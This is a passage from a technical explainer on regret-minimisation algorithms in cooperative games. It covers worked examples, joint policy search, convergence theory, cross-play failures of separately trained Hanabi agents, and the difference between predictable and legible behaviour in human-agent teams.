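Emmons and colleagues point out that a forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members must share a policy. The driver at the first junction should continue and the driver at the second should exit, but neither knows which junction they are at. A sign at each junction would guarantee a payoff of 4.

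Randomising can also help copies of a program that cannot communicate. Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. The designers want to learn which content people like. With a deterministic policy, every phone would show the same content and the designers would learn very little, so each copy should choose at random. If the designers could give each phone its own number, they could instead assign the content in advance.

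A team never needs to randomise if its members have agreed on their roles and can recognise those roles whenever they act, but it may need to otherwise.

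## What the algorithm does when players share a payoff

CFR's regret bound also holds in cooperative games, but low regret does not guarantee a good team score. The lever game is small enough to show this by hand.

### The lever game by hand

This is a worked calculation, not a published experiment. Each player makes only one decision, so CFR reduces to regret matching. As is usual, both players start by choosing among the ten levers with equal probability, and they update at the same time.

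In the first round, each of the nine better levers matches the partner's choice one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 on average. The 0.9 lever earns 0.09. The current policy earns 0.099, so only the better levers have positive regret, and both players drop the 0.9 lever.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of each better lever | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| Payoff of the 0.9 lever | 0.09 | 0 |
| Payoff of the current policy | 0.099 | 1/9 |
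| Regret for each better lever | 0.001 | 0 |
| Regret for the 0.9 lever | −0.009 | −1/9 |
| Next policy | 1/9 on each better lever | unchanged |

In every later round, the players choose evenly among the same nine levers as in the second and earn about 0.11 on average. They could earn 0.9 if both pulled the lever they dropped. Yet no lever's total regret ever exceeds 0.001, so the algorithm has minimised regret almost perfectly. Regret matching+ and alternating updates lead to the same policies.

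A slightly higher starting probability on one of the better levers is enough to make both players settle on it. Suppose both start with probability 0.109 on the third lever and 0.099 on each of the others. On average, pulling the third lever earns 0.109, pulling any of the other better levers earns 0.099, and following the current policy earns about 0.0991. Only the third lever has positive regret, so from the second round onwards both players always pull it and earn 1. If the initial difference is one tenth as large, this takes one more round. If the seventh lever had started with the higher probability instead, both players would have settled on that one.

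The players need a stronger initial bias to settle on the 0.9 lever. If they treat the other nine levers alike, they must start with a probability above about 11% of pulling it.

The result of 0.11 therefore depends on a perfectly balanced start. A program that samples the game or starts from random policies would break the balance by chance and usually end up scoring a full point in self-play. The balanced case alone is not a fair test of CFR, but a team can also get stuck without that balance.

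### Improvements that need two changes at once

Suppose one player sees a number from 0 to 3 and sends two binary signals, and a partner then guesses the number. Both score 1 if the guess is right. After some training, they have arrived at this code:

| Number | Signals | Partner's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |

The sender never sends 11, and the partner would guess 0 if it received 11. The team scores 0.75 on average, but it would always score 1 if the sender used 11 for the number 3 and the partner read it that way.

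Neither change helps alone. If only the sender changes, the partner guesses 0 and is still wrong. If only the partner changes, the outcome is the same because the sender never sends 11. CFR calculates each player's regret with the other's current policy held fixed, so it finds no regret for either change. It also weights the partner's regrets after 11 by the probability that the sender sends 11, which is zero, so the partner's reading of 11 doesn't change.

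CFR has some protection against this trap because it starts with even probabilities. If the partner still guessed at random after 11, sending 11 for the number 3 would succeed a quarter of the time, so the sender would have a reason to use it and the partner would have a reason to learn what it meant. The players get trapped only if earlier rounds have taught the partner to misread a signal that nobody now sends.

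The guarantee of a coarse correlated equilibrium does not rule out such results, because it concerns only what a player could gain by committing to a different policy while the others play as before. A guarantee of a Nash equilibrium would not rule them out either, since the code in the table is already one.

The same difficulty affects any method that improves one player at a time. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that teammates who take turns finding their best policies reach a Nash equilibrium, but it can be arbitrarily far from the best joint policy. Finding even a nearly optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete in the standard model of such teams, which implies that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. CFR's failure to find the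 best joint policy is therefore unsurprising, and no practical alternative is guaranteed to find it in every large game.

In small games, a team can avoid the trap by planning as if it had a coordinator. The coordinator sees only public information and gives each player a complete rule, such as "send 11 if your number is 3 and 10 if it is 2". It chooses all the players' rules together, so it can change a signal and how teammates interpret it at the same time. The team doesn't need an actual coordinator during the game, because each player can have a copy of the same plan.

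Sokota and colleagues tested this idea on six tiny cooperative games, averaging 32 runs of each method. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, solved three of the games when each player learned independently. Four other, more elaborate methods each solved between one and four. Q-learning solved all six when a coordinator did the learning. CFR was not among the methods tested, but the comparison suggests that the obstacle is separate learning rather than the use of regret.

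The drawback is the number of possible rules. If one player has two possible hands, the other has three, and each player has five actions, the coordinator must choose among 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations at a single decision point. Sokota and colleagues also built a neural-network version that solved two larger games in most runs, but it could not handle full Hanabi.

### Joint policy search

In 2020, Tian and colleagues measured how far CFR falls short in cooperative games and proposed joint policy search to improve its policies. The method starts from an existing joint policy and picks information sets that can follow one another, such as the sender's decision and then the partner's. It tries different actions at all of them at once and keeps the combination that raises the team's payoff most. If no combination helps, it leaves the policy unchanged, so the result is never worse than the starting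 point.

Recalculating the value of the whole game for every combination would be slow. Tian and colleagues proved that the change in the team's payoff is exactly

Σ π′(h) · (u′(h) − u(h)), summed over all histories h where the policy has changed

Here u(h) is the team's expected payoff from h under the old policies, and u′(h) is its expected payoff if the player uses the new policy for this one action and everyone follows the old policies afterwards. The weight π′(h) is the probability of reaching h under the new policies.

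This resembles counterfactual regret, but the weight is different. CFR uses the other players' old probabilities and leaves out the player's own. In the signalling example, the sender's change contributes nothing to the sum, because the old partner would misread 11. The partner's change contributes 1/4 × (1 − 0), because under the new policies the partner sees 11 whenever the number is 3. CFR gives the partner's change a weight of zero. The sum is therefore 0.25, the full improvement from 0.75 to 1.

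Tian and colleagues compared CFR with two neural-network methods on four kinds of two-player game. One was A2C, a policy-gradient method. The other was the Bayesian action decoder (BAD), which Foerster and colleagues had designed for cooperative games and which explicitly tracks what actions reveal about hidden information. The games were:

- **Communication:** the signalling game above, with between three and seven binary signals and a number for every possible combination.
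- **Mini-Hanabi:** a game with 53 states and a maximum score of 10.
- **Bidding:** each player has a private number, and they take turns to make higher bids or pass. The team earns the last bid if the two numbers add up to at least that much, and otherwise earns nothing.
- **Mini-bridge:** a similar game with two suits, where the best suit depends on both players' cards and a failed bid costs a point.

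The table gives average scores. "Size" is the number of signals in the communication game and sets the range of private numbers in the bidding games.

| Game and size | CFR | CFR, then joint search | A2C | BAD | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Communication, 5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Communication, 6 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
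| Communication, 7 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Mini-Hanabi | 9.11 | 9.50 | 8.20 | 9.47 | 10 |
| Bidding, 4 | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| Bidding, 8 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.79 | 4.99 | 5.06 |
| Bidding, 16 | 10.47 | 10.56 | 9.97 | 9.81 | 10.75 |
| Mini-bridge, 3 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Mini-bridge, 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.84 |
| Mini-bridge, 5 | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 2.89 |

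Averaged over 1,000 runs with different random seeds, CFR scored below the best known score in every game, and joint search raised the average every time. In six of the eleven games, at least one CFR run found the best known solution. In the larger versions of the communication game, CFR left about 15% of the numbers without a working signal. Running CFR for longer before the search did not improve the final result.

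The table also contains the best evidence in CFR's favour. CFR beat A2C in ten of the eleven games and lost the other by 0.01. Although CFR was made for games between opponents and BAD for games between partners, CFR beat BAD in six games, including the largest game of each type that came in several sizes. BAD did better in the other five, which were mostly small.

Part of this advantage may arise because CFR kept its policies in an exact table and could visit the whole game, while A2C and BAD trained neural networks on samples of play. Tian and colleagues also made CFR's policies deterministic before scoring them, which slightly raised its scores. The comparison shows that CFR is a respectable way to find a joint policy in a small game, but it provides little evidence about games too large for a table.

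CFR was also a useful starting point for the search. In every game except the communication game, joint search did worse when it started from a uniformly random policy than when it started from CFR's policy, because it got stuck in local optima that CFR avoided. Starting from BAD's policy gave better results than starting from CFR's in some mini-bridge games, but worse results in the largest bidding game.

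Joint search can also get stuck, because it changes only one chain of decisions at a time. In Mini-Hanabi it averaged 9.50, but the average rose to 10 when the program evaluated each change using a single sampled history per information set. Sampling sometimes makes a harmful change look good, which can move the team out of a poor solution. It also removes the guarantee that the result never gets worse, so the program has to keep the best policy found so far.

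#### Bridge bidding

Tian and colleagues then applied joint search to bidding in contract bridge, in which two partners use bids to describe their hands while competing with another pair. The game has far too many situations to list in a table, so they added the search to a neural network they had trained with A2C.

The researchers' most useful test compared three ways of continuing to train the original program. Each resulting program played ten separately trained versions of the original, with scores in international match points (IMPs) per deal. A top professional team would beat an advanced amateur team by about 1.5 IMPs per deal.

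| Further training | IMPs per deal |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one player's bids | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Joint search over both partners' bids | 0.66 ± 0.11 |

Searching for improvements to one player's play helped a little, but it helped much more to search for improvements to both partners' play. This supports the explanation from the small games, although neither version used CFR.

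After 14 days of training, the program also beat WBridge5, a former computer bridge champion, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. The original network had beaten WBridge5 by 0.29 with the same standard error, so this match is weaker evidence for joint search. The cards were also played by a solver that could see all four hands, and WBridge5's bidding does not assume such perfect play.

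### How quickly regret matching reaches an equilibrium

Most of the theory on whether regret matching reaches any equilibrium in a cooperative game, and how long it takes, concerns potential games. In these games, one function, the potential, rises by exactly as much as any player gains by changing strategy alone. Common-payoff games are potential games because the shared payoff is a potential.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that ordinary regret matching can be extremely slow in these games. Their proof uses payoff tables like this one, in which both players receive the amount shown:

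| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the players start at row 1, column 1. The row player can raise the payoff to 2 by moving to row 4, and the column player can then raise it to 3 by moving to column 4. They keep taking turns, moving along a spiral, until the payoff reaches 7. At each point on the way, only one move by one player improves the payoff.

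Regret matching follows this path, but each step takes longer than the last. While the players earn 1, 2 or 3, row 3 would earn nothing, so its regret total falls further below zero in every round. When row 3 becomes the best choice, its total rises by only 1 per round, and the row player doesn't try it until the total is above zero. The column player then faces the same delay.

The delays are much longer in larger payoff tables. The proof's lower bound is about 640 million rounds when each player has 11 actions, and about 10³¹ when each has 21. A similar result holds when the players start by giving every action equal probability. Average regret still falls at the usual rate during the delay, so the history of play can be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium long before the current policies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

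Regret matching+ avoids these deficits because it never lets a total fall below zero. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, if a player could gain g by switching to its best response, one update of regret matching+ raises its payoff by at least

g² / S

where S is the sum of its regret totals after the update, and its partners' policies stay fixed. When players update in turn, the team's payoff therefore never falls. It also cannot rise forever, so the players must eventually run out of large gains.

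The size of S determines how long this takes. With m actions and payoffs that vary by at most 1, S is at most m√T after T rounds. If each player updates only when it could gain more than ε, and at least one player could do so in every round, the team's payoff must rise by at least ε²√T/m in total. This rise cannot exceed the payoff's full range, D, so T is at most (mD)²/ε⁴. In the lever game, with ε equal to 0.01, the limit is 10 billion rounds.

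Anagnostides and colleagues showed that shrinking old regrets over time lowers the bound, but they left open whether regrets really grow as fast as √T in potential games. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, answered this for players who take turns updating. They proved that each update increases the length of a player's vector of regret totals by at most √(m − 1) times the payoff gained in that update. Since the team's payoff is bounded, the regrets are bounded too.

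In the lever game, this means no lever's total regret can exceed 3, however long the players train. The worst-case number of rounds falls from 10 billion to about 95,000, though the hand calculation above settled in one or two.

The new result does not cover plain regret matching, and its proof for potential games does not apply when players update simultaneously.

Other popular learning rules share the weakness of plain regret matching. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that a broad family of algorithms, including Hedge, can take exponentially long in two-player cooperative games. Fictitious play can be even slower when there are many players. Like plain regret matching, these methods keep counting an action's past poor results in full, even after it has become the best choice.

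These theorems do not directly show how CFR+ behaves in a game like Hanabi. The results for potential games assume that each player makes a single choice. The more general results for regret matching+ allow many choices, but they use the ordinary slope of the team's payoff. That slope includes the player's own probability of reaching a decision, which CFR leaves out.

### What a local solution promises

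In these cooperative games, the fast-convergence results for regret matching+ guarantee a local solution, which is a joint policy from which no small change in the probabilities would noticeably raise the payoff. When each player makes one choice, this is the same as an approximate Nash equilibrium. The results don't guarantee that the payoff is good, let alone close to the best possible.

In the lever game, even the mixture that earns 0.11 is a local solution. Reaching a local solution faster therefore has limited value if the starting point leads to a poor one.

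CFR's proof does not cover a team treated as a single player, because the proof requires perfect recall and this player forgets some of what it has seen whenever a different teammate acts. Changing a signal and its reading together would count as one change of policy for the combined player, which should show up as regret. But Bošanský and colleagues give an example in which a forgetful player has no counterfactual regret at any information set, yet its policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

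To avoid CFR's questionable weights, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies regret matching to the slope of the payoff at each information set. Like CFR, this method treats each decision as if a separate player made it, so it still finds only local solutions.

One study compared several versions of regret matching with gradient descent on 61 problems. Some involved an agent that could not tell a test from real use, others involved a searcher that privacy rules required to forget, and the rest were random. Regret matching+ matched the best payoff found by any method on 43 problems, compared with 37 for AMSGrad, a more sophisticated version of gradient descent, and 27 for ordinary gradient descent, even though both gradient methods had tuned settings. Within the limits on time and iterations, AMSGrad met the test for a local solution on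 60 problems and regret matching+ on 55.

On the problems that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, regret matching and gradient descent both reached the best possible payoff whenever a commercial solver could establish what it was. The solver could do this only for fairly small problems, and none of the 61 problems was a team card game. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both kinds of method settle on a local solution arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

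## Why separately trained partners fail together

A joint policy can be perfect and still fail with a new partner. In the signalling games of the last section, a team scores full marks with any code that gives each number its own signal. Two teams can therefore learn different perfect codes, and a player from one team will then misread a player from the other.

### Conventions and equilibrium selection

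The philosopher David Lewis analysed such codes in his 1969 book *Convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example, because a driver who switches alone risks a crash, and driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it.

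In game theory, a convention is one equilibrium among several, and the players' problem of ending up in the same one is called equilibrium selection. MacQueen illustrates this with a standard game, the battle of the sexes. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player: a | Column player: b |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row player: b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Both players choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. Suppose the row player learned a in one training run and the column player learned b in another. Each has learned half of an equilibrium, but together they get nothing. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where policies from different equilibria are interchangeable.

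Designers can try to avoid the problem by using a training method that leads everyone to the same equilibrium. MacQueen points out that they then have to agree on the method, which is another equilibrium selection problem.

Hanabi has many equilibria. Hu and colleagues note that relabelling the colours leaves the game unchanged. A convention that gives each colour of hint its own meaning therefore has 120 equally good versions, one for each way of matching five colours to five meanings. Some equilibria are bad. Bard and colleagues describe one in which nobody hints deliberately and everybody ignores hints, so no player can improve the result alone.

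### Vulnerability

MacQueen wanted to explain why self-play works so well in multiplayer poker, where it has no general guarantee. The explanation uses a measure called vulnerability, which is the payoff a player loses when new players take the other seats:

vulnerability = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′)

Here s is the joint policy from training, sᵢ is player i's part of it, and the minimum is over every combination s′ of policies the new players might use. Vulnerability resembles exploitability but is measured from the player's payoff in training rather than the value of the game. The researcher chooses whether the new players can be any players at all or only those who learned by self-play in separate runs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has zero vulnerability either way.

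MacQueen's idea is that some multiplayer games are nearly collections of two-player games. In such a collection, each player plays a separate constant-sum game against every other player, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. (In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so it is strategically the same as a zero-sum game.)

This structure is not enough to protect a player. Suppose A can relax or defend, while B and C can each attack A or each other. A successful attack takes one point from the victim, and if B and C attack each other, their attacks cancel out. In one equilibrium, A relaxes while B and C attack each other. If only B switches to attacking A, it gains a point from A but loses one to C. If both switch, A loses two points.

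A was at risk because B and C each had a profitable attack available in their separate games with A, and only their fight held them back. MacQueen therefore adds a second condition, that the players' strategies must also be close to equilibrium in each two-player game taken separately. With n players, vulnerability is then at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

where γ is the most that anyone could gain by changing strategy in one of the two-player games, and δ is the largest difference between a player's payoff in the real game and in the collection.

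### The same test on poker and a cooperative game

MacQueen tested this on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and a small cooperative game called Tiny Hanabi. For Kuhn poker, MacQueen ran CFR 30 times from different random starting policies, then tried all 27,000 ways of filling the three seats with players from these runs. MacQueen repeated the whole experiment 30 times, for 900 training runs in all. The Leduc experiment had the same design but used CFR+, which is faster. Tiny Hanabi needed only one set of 30 CFR runs.

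| | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Tiny Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | CFR | CFR+ | CFR |
| Iterations per run | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest δ | 0.0044 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| Largest γ | 0.00025 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Vulnerability | under 0.009 | under 0.032 | about 1 |

The limits on vulnerability in poker follow from MacQueen's bounds and how far they exceeded the measured values. Both poker games have an ante of 1, so even the worst replacement of opponents cost a Kuhn player less than a hundredth of an ante per hand.

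The poker strategies were not all the same. MacQueen compared how often they led to each possible course of play, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The most dissimilar pair in each set differed by 0.32 on average in Kuhn poker and by 0.22 in Leduc.

Researchers had earlier run CFR on three-player Leduc for 100 million iterations and found that a player could still gain 0.130 by changing strategy. In 30 new runs of ordinary CFR, MacQueen found a gain of at most 0.017 after 10,000 iterations.

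The poker results cover only opponents who also learned by CFR or CFR+. MacQueen calculated that δ is at least 0.125 for three-player Kuhn poker as a whole, about 30 times the largest value near the CFR strategies. Opponents who play differently could therefore do more damage.

In Tiny Hanabi, the first player privately sees one of two equally likely hands, A or B, and sends one of two signals. The other two players each guess the hand, and everyone receives 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise. Two codes work perfectly, because either signal can stand for A. Some of the CFR runs settled on one code and some on the other. Vulnerability was about 1, which is the full payoff, because guessers who use one code always misread a signaller who uses the other.

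Vulnerability measures the worst case, so the typical loss is smaller. If the two codes are equally common and each player comes from a different run, all three share a code one time in four, and the team averages 0.25. That is still worse than the 0.5 the team would average if both guessers ignored the signal and always chose A.

The runs disagree because their starting policies are random, but starting every action with equal probability would stop the team from improving. Neither signal would carry any information, so no action would have positive regret and the team would keep averaging 0.25. The lever game has the same problem. Designers could all use the same uneven starting policies, but that would mean agreeing on a convention in advance.

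Tiny Hanabi is an extreme case because its two codes are exactly equally good. If every training run of a cooperative game found the same joint policy, separately trained partners would do as well as partners trained together. The failure therefore requires both a shared payoff and several incompatible ways to do well.

### The same failure in full Hanabi

Agents trained without CFR fail in the same way in two-player Hanabi. Researchers usually train several agents with the same method and record the average score of every pairing in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play–cross-play gap as the difference between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score.

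| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.1 | 17.7 |

ACHA is a policy-gradient agent that Bard and colleagues trained for 20 billion turns. The cross-play figure comes from a survey by Siu and colleagues, who warn that the studies they cover used different test conditions. SAD, the Simplified Action Decoder, is Hu and Foerster's method for keeping exploration from confusing partners. Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. Leaving out the worst agent raises SAD's cross-play average to 3.0, the figure in Siu and colleagues' survey.

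In the third row, the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. This changed the self-play score by about 0.1 and the cross-play score by about 15, so a designer who looked only at self-play would have missed nearly all of the difference.

Self-play can also produce compatible agents. Bard and colleagues trained Rainbow, a reinforcement learner that estimates the value of each action, and its separate runs arrived at nearly the same strategy. The agents mostly hinted ranks, typically to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that the runs converged because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left few possible conventions. They also suggest that because its early games almost all ended in failure, the runs may have begun learning from similar value estimates. Rainbow scored 20.6 in self-play, about two points less than ACHA,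 though it had far less training.

Pairing runs of the same program might understate the problem, since real partners would come from designers who each wrote their own code. Wolski and colleagues checked this with Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to discourage arbitrary conventions. They trained 22 variants of the program on Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 that played well enough with themselves. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 for agents from the same variant and 4.85 for agents from different variants, not a meaningful difference. Pairing runs of the same program therefore seems to be a fair test of Other-Play in Yokai. Ordinary self-play, which does nothing to discourage arbitrary conventions, might be more sensitive to differences in the code.

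### Deterministic but unreadable

Randomness does not explain these failures, even though CFR often produces randomised policies in poker. A Tiny Hanabi team can earn the full payoff of 1 only if the signaller and both guessers always follow their code. A vulnerability of about 1 requires a training payoff of about 1, so the CFR players that failed so completely with separately trained partners were deterministic, or very nearly.

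Separately trained agents can also clash in Hanabi. When Bard and colleagues measured ACHA's final self-play scores, the agents always took the action their policy rated highest. Even so, one agent used colour hints to mean that a teammate could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues found a similar clash between two SAD agents. One hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other read that hint as "play your second card".

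A partner can also be slightly random and still easy to interpret. Suppose the signaller in Tiny Hanabi uses the same code as both guessers but sends the wrong signal 10% of the time. The team then averages 0.9. If the signaller never makes a mistake but uses the opposite code, the team averages 0. Removing the randomness from a policy can recover the lost 0.1, but the team will still average 0 if the signaller and guessers use opposite codes.

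### Measuring conventions directly

A low cross-play score suggests that partners have different conventions, but does not show what those conventions are. *The Convention Gap* introduced a more direct measure for Hanabi. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the card will not fit, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

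Suppose hints show that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack needs a 2 and the blue stack needs a 4. Eight cards the player can't see fit this description, and three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s). Based only on the literal content of the hints, the probability that playing the card fails is 5/8. If players in such positions fail only 10% of the time, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate is 52.5 percentage points.

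With a fair shuffle and no peeking, the gap approaches zero over many games if partners' choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The calculated odds are then correct for any card the player chooses, so no method of choosing can beat those odds on average. A positive gap shows that partners' choices carried extra information. It does not prove that the players had agreed on a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap.

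Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to 9,017 plays by 155 people on a public Hanabi website, and to agents trained by off-belief learning. This method trains agents in successive levels. Level 1 learns to interpret past actions only literally, and each later level may read more into them. The gap rose with each level, from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and was 26.2 for humans.

The gap does not measure skill. The humans had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged only 18.5 points per game, compared with Level 5's 24.2. The humans also don't represent people in general, because the website's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

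The table shows where the information came from. Gaps are in percentage points, and the share is the percentage of all plays that occurred in each situation.

| Situation | Human gap | Human share | Level 5 gap | Level 5 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just pointed to the card | 40.9 | 29.0 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| A colour hint has just pointed to a different card | 61.3 | 2.6 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
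| A rank hint has just pointed to a different card | 41.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

For both humans and level 5, a colour hint usually means "play this card". This convention accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap. Based on the hint's literal meaning alone, the cards that level 5 played straight after a colour hint had a 41% chance of failing, but fewer than 1% failed.

Indirect hints are different. In the clearest cases, a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Taken literally, the hints implied a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays.

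These plays match a convention called the finesse, and an example from Bard and colleagues shows how much it depends on a partner knowing it. The red stack is empty and the white stack needs a 2. The first player tells the third player that one of their cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but the third player will take it for the white one and try to play it. The second player can see this mistake coming and must infer that the first player gave the hint because the second player holds the red 1 and should play it first. The convention specifies where that card is, such as the newest position in the hand. If the second player does not know the convention, the third player plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

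Level 5 relies heavily on conventions but lacks one that experienced human players use. So an agent with a large convention gap may still misread a person's hints.

Fukushima and Puphal also measured what a team loses by giving up a convention. They prevented level 5 agents from playing a card that they knew only by its colour, and the average score fell by 5.8 points, to about 18. ACHA and SAD agents with clashing conventions scored between 1 and 3. The agents and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that misreading a partner's hints lowers the score much more than being unable to act on them.

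People run the same risk with an unfamiliar program. *The Convention Gap* includes 15,472 plays by people who were paired with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and the third, Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a literal failure probability of 38% to 41%, but 34.4% of those plays failed with Outer, compared with 14.4% with the best of the three partners.

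## What predictability means and whether people want it in a partner

The agents in the last section were predictable in the sense that they were deterministic, but partners from other training runs still could not interpret their moves. *Human-Agent Teamwork* notes that predictability lacks a clear definition and that researchers in different fields use different terms for it. Four meanings matter here, and a single Hanabi hint can show how they differ.

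Suppose an agent sees that its partner holds a red 1, which would start the red stack. The agent wants the partner to play the card, so it hints red.

| Meaning of "predictable" | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | The agent always hints red in exactly this situation |
| Known policy | The partner knows how likely the agent is to hint red in each situation |
| Expected | A partner who knew that the agent wanted the card played would have guessed that it would hint red |
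| Readable | A partner who sees the red hint can tell that the agent wants the card played |

An agent that always hints red here is deterministic, but a stranger might misread the hint as "discard your first card". Now suppose the red 1 is the partner's only 1, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between hinting red and hinting 1. The partner can't predict which hint will come, but can easily understand either one if they know that the agent gives these hints only for playable cards.

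Knowing a player's policy isn't always enough to interpret their actions. An opponent who knows a balanced poker strategy still cannot tell whether a particular bet is a bluff. Someone who knows the policy can infer a hidden fact from an action only if the action depends on that fact.

Determinism is a property of the agent alone, whereas the other three meanings also depend on the partner.

### Predictable and legible motion

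*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formally distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

Their models assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost, such as the shortest. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the matching measure of legibility:

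legibility = ∫ P(g* | motion up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here g* is the robot's real goal, P is the probability the observer assigns to it, and f(t) puts more weight on the early part of the motion. Both integrals run from the start of the motion to its end.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two objects side by side. A straight path is efficient, but for most of the way it could lead to either object. A path that first swings away from the wrong object is longer but lets an observer identify the goal sooner. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for a four-second reach.

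| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Observer's confidence, straight path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Observer's confidence, curved path | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The straight path is more predictable and the curved path is more legible. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

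Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal easier to read only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the motion people expect. Novices became better at reading its goal within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and they became less confident. A robot with a readable goal can still move unpredictably. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of jitter and abrupt changes of plan.

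Hints can produce the same conflict. Suppose a Hanabi player believes that a partner who wants a card played hints its colour 60% of the time and its rank 40%, while a partner who wants it kept hints its colour 90% of the time and its rank 10%. If the player considers the two aims equally likely before the hint, the probability that the partner wants the card played is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% after a colour hint and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% after a rank hint. The player therefore expects a partner who wants the card played to hint its colour more often, but a rank hint is stronger evidence of that aim.

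Dragan and colleagues argue that legibility matters more when a robot works closely with a person, and Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the same may hold in Hanabi. That seems right for interpreting hints, but Hanabi players also have to anticipate what their partners will do. A player who sees a valuable card in a partner's hand has to guess whether the partner is about to discard it, because a warning uses up a token.

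### Mutual predictability in joint work

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long treated predictability as a requirement for teamwork. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, write that participants in a joint activity must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain a stock of shared knowledge called common ground. They include predictability because, when tasks depend heavily on each other, people can plan their own part only if they can accurately predict what the others will do.

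In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) add that each participant is responsible for making its own actions predictable. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid a shorter but more complicated route. If she turns down a lot of side streets, Bob may decide she is lost and stop following her.

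Shared habits also let a player learn from what a partner does not do. In Hanabi, if a partner normally warns about valuable cards and has not done so, the player can infer that their oldest card is probably safe to discard.

Skilled teams get this predictability from long experience together, through which they develop their own coordination habits. Organisations with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. Separately trained agents have neither shared experience nor explicit procedures. Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

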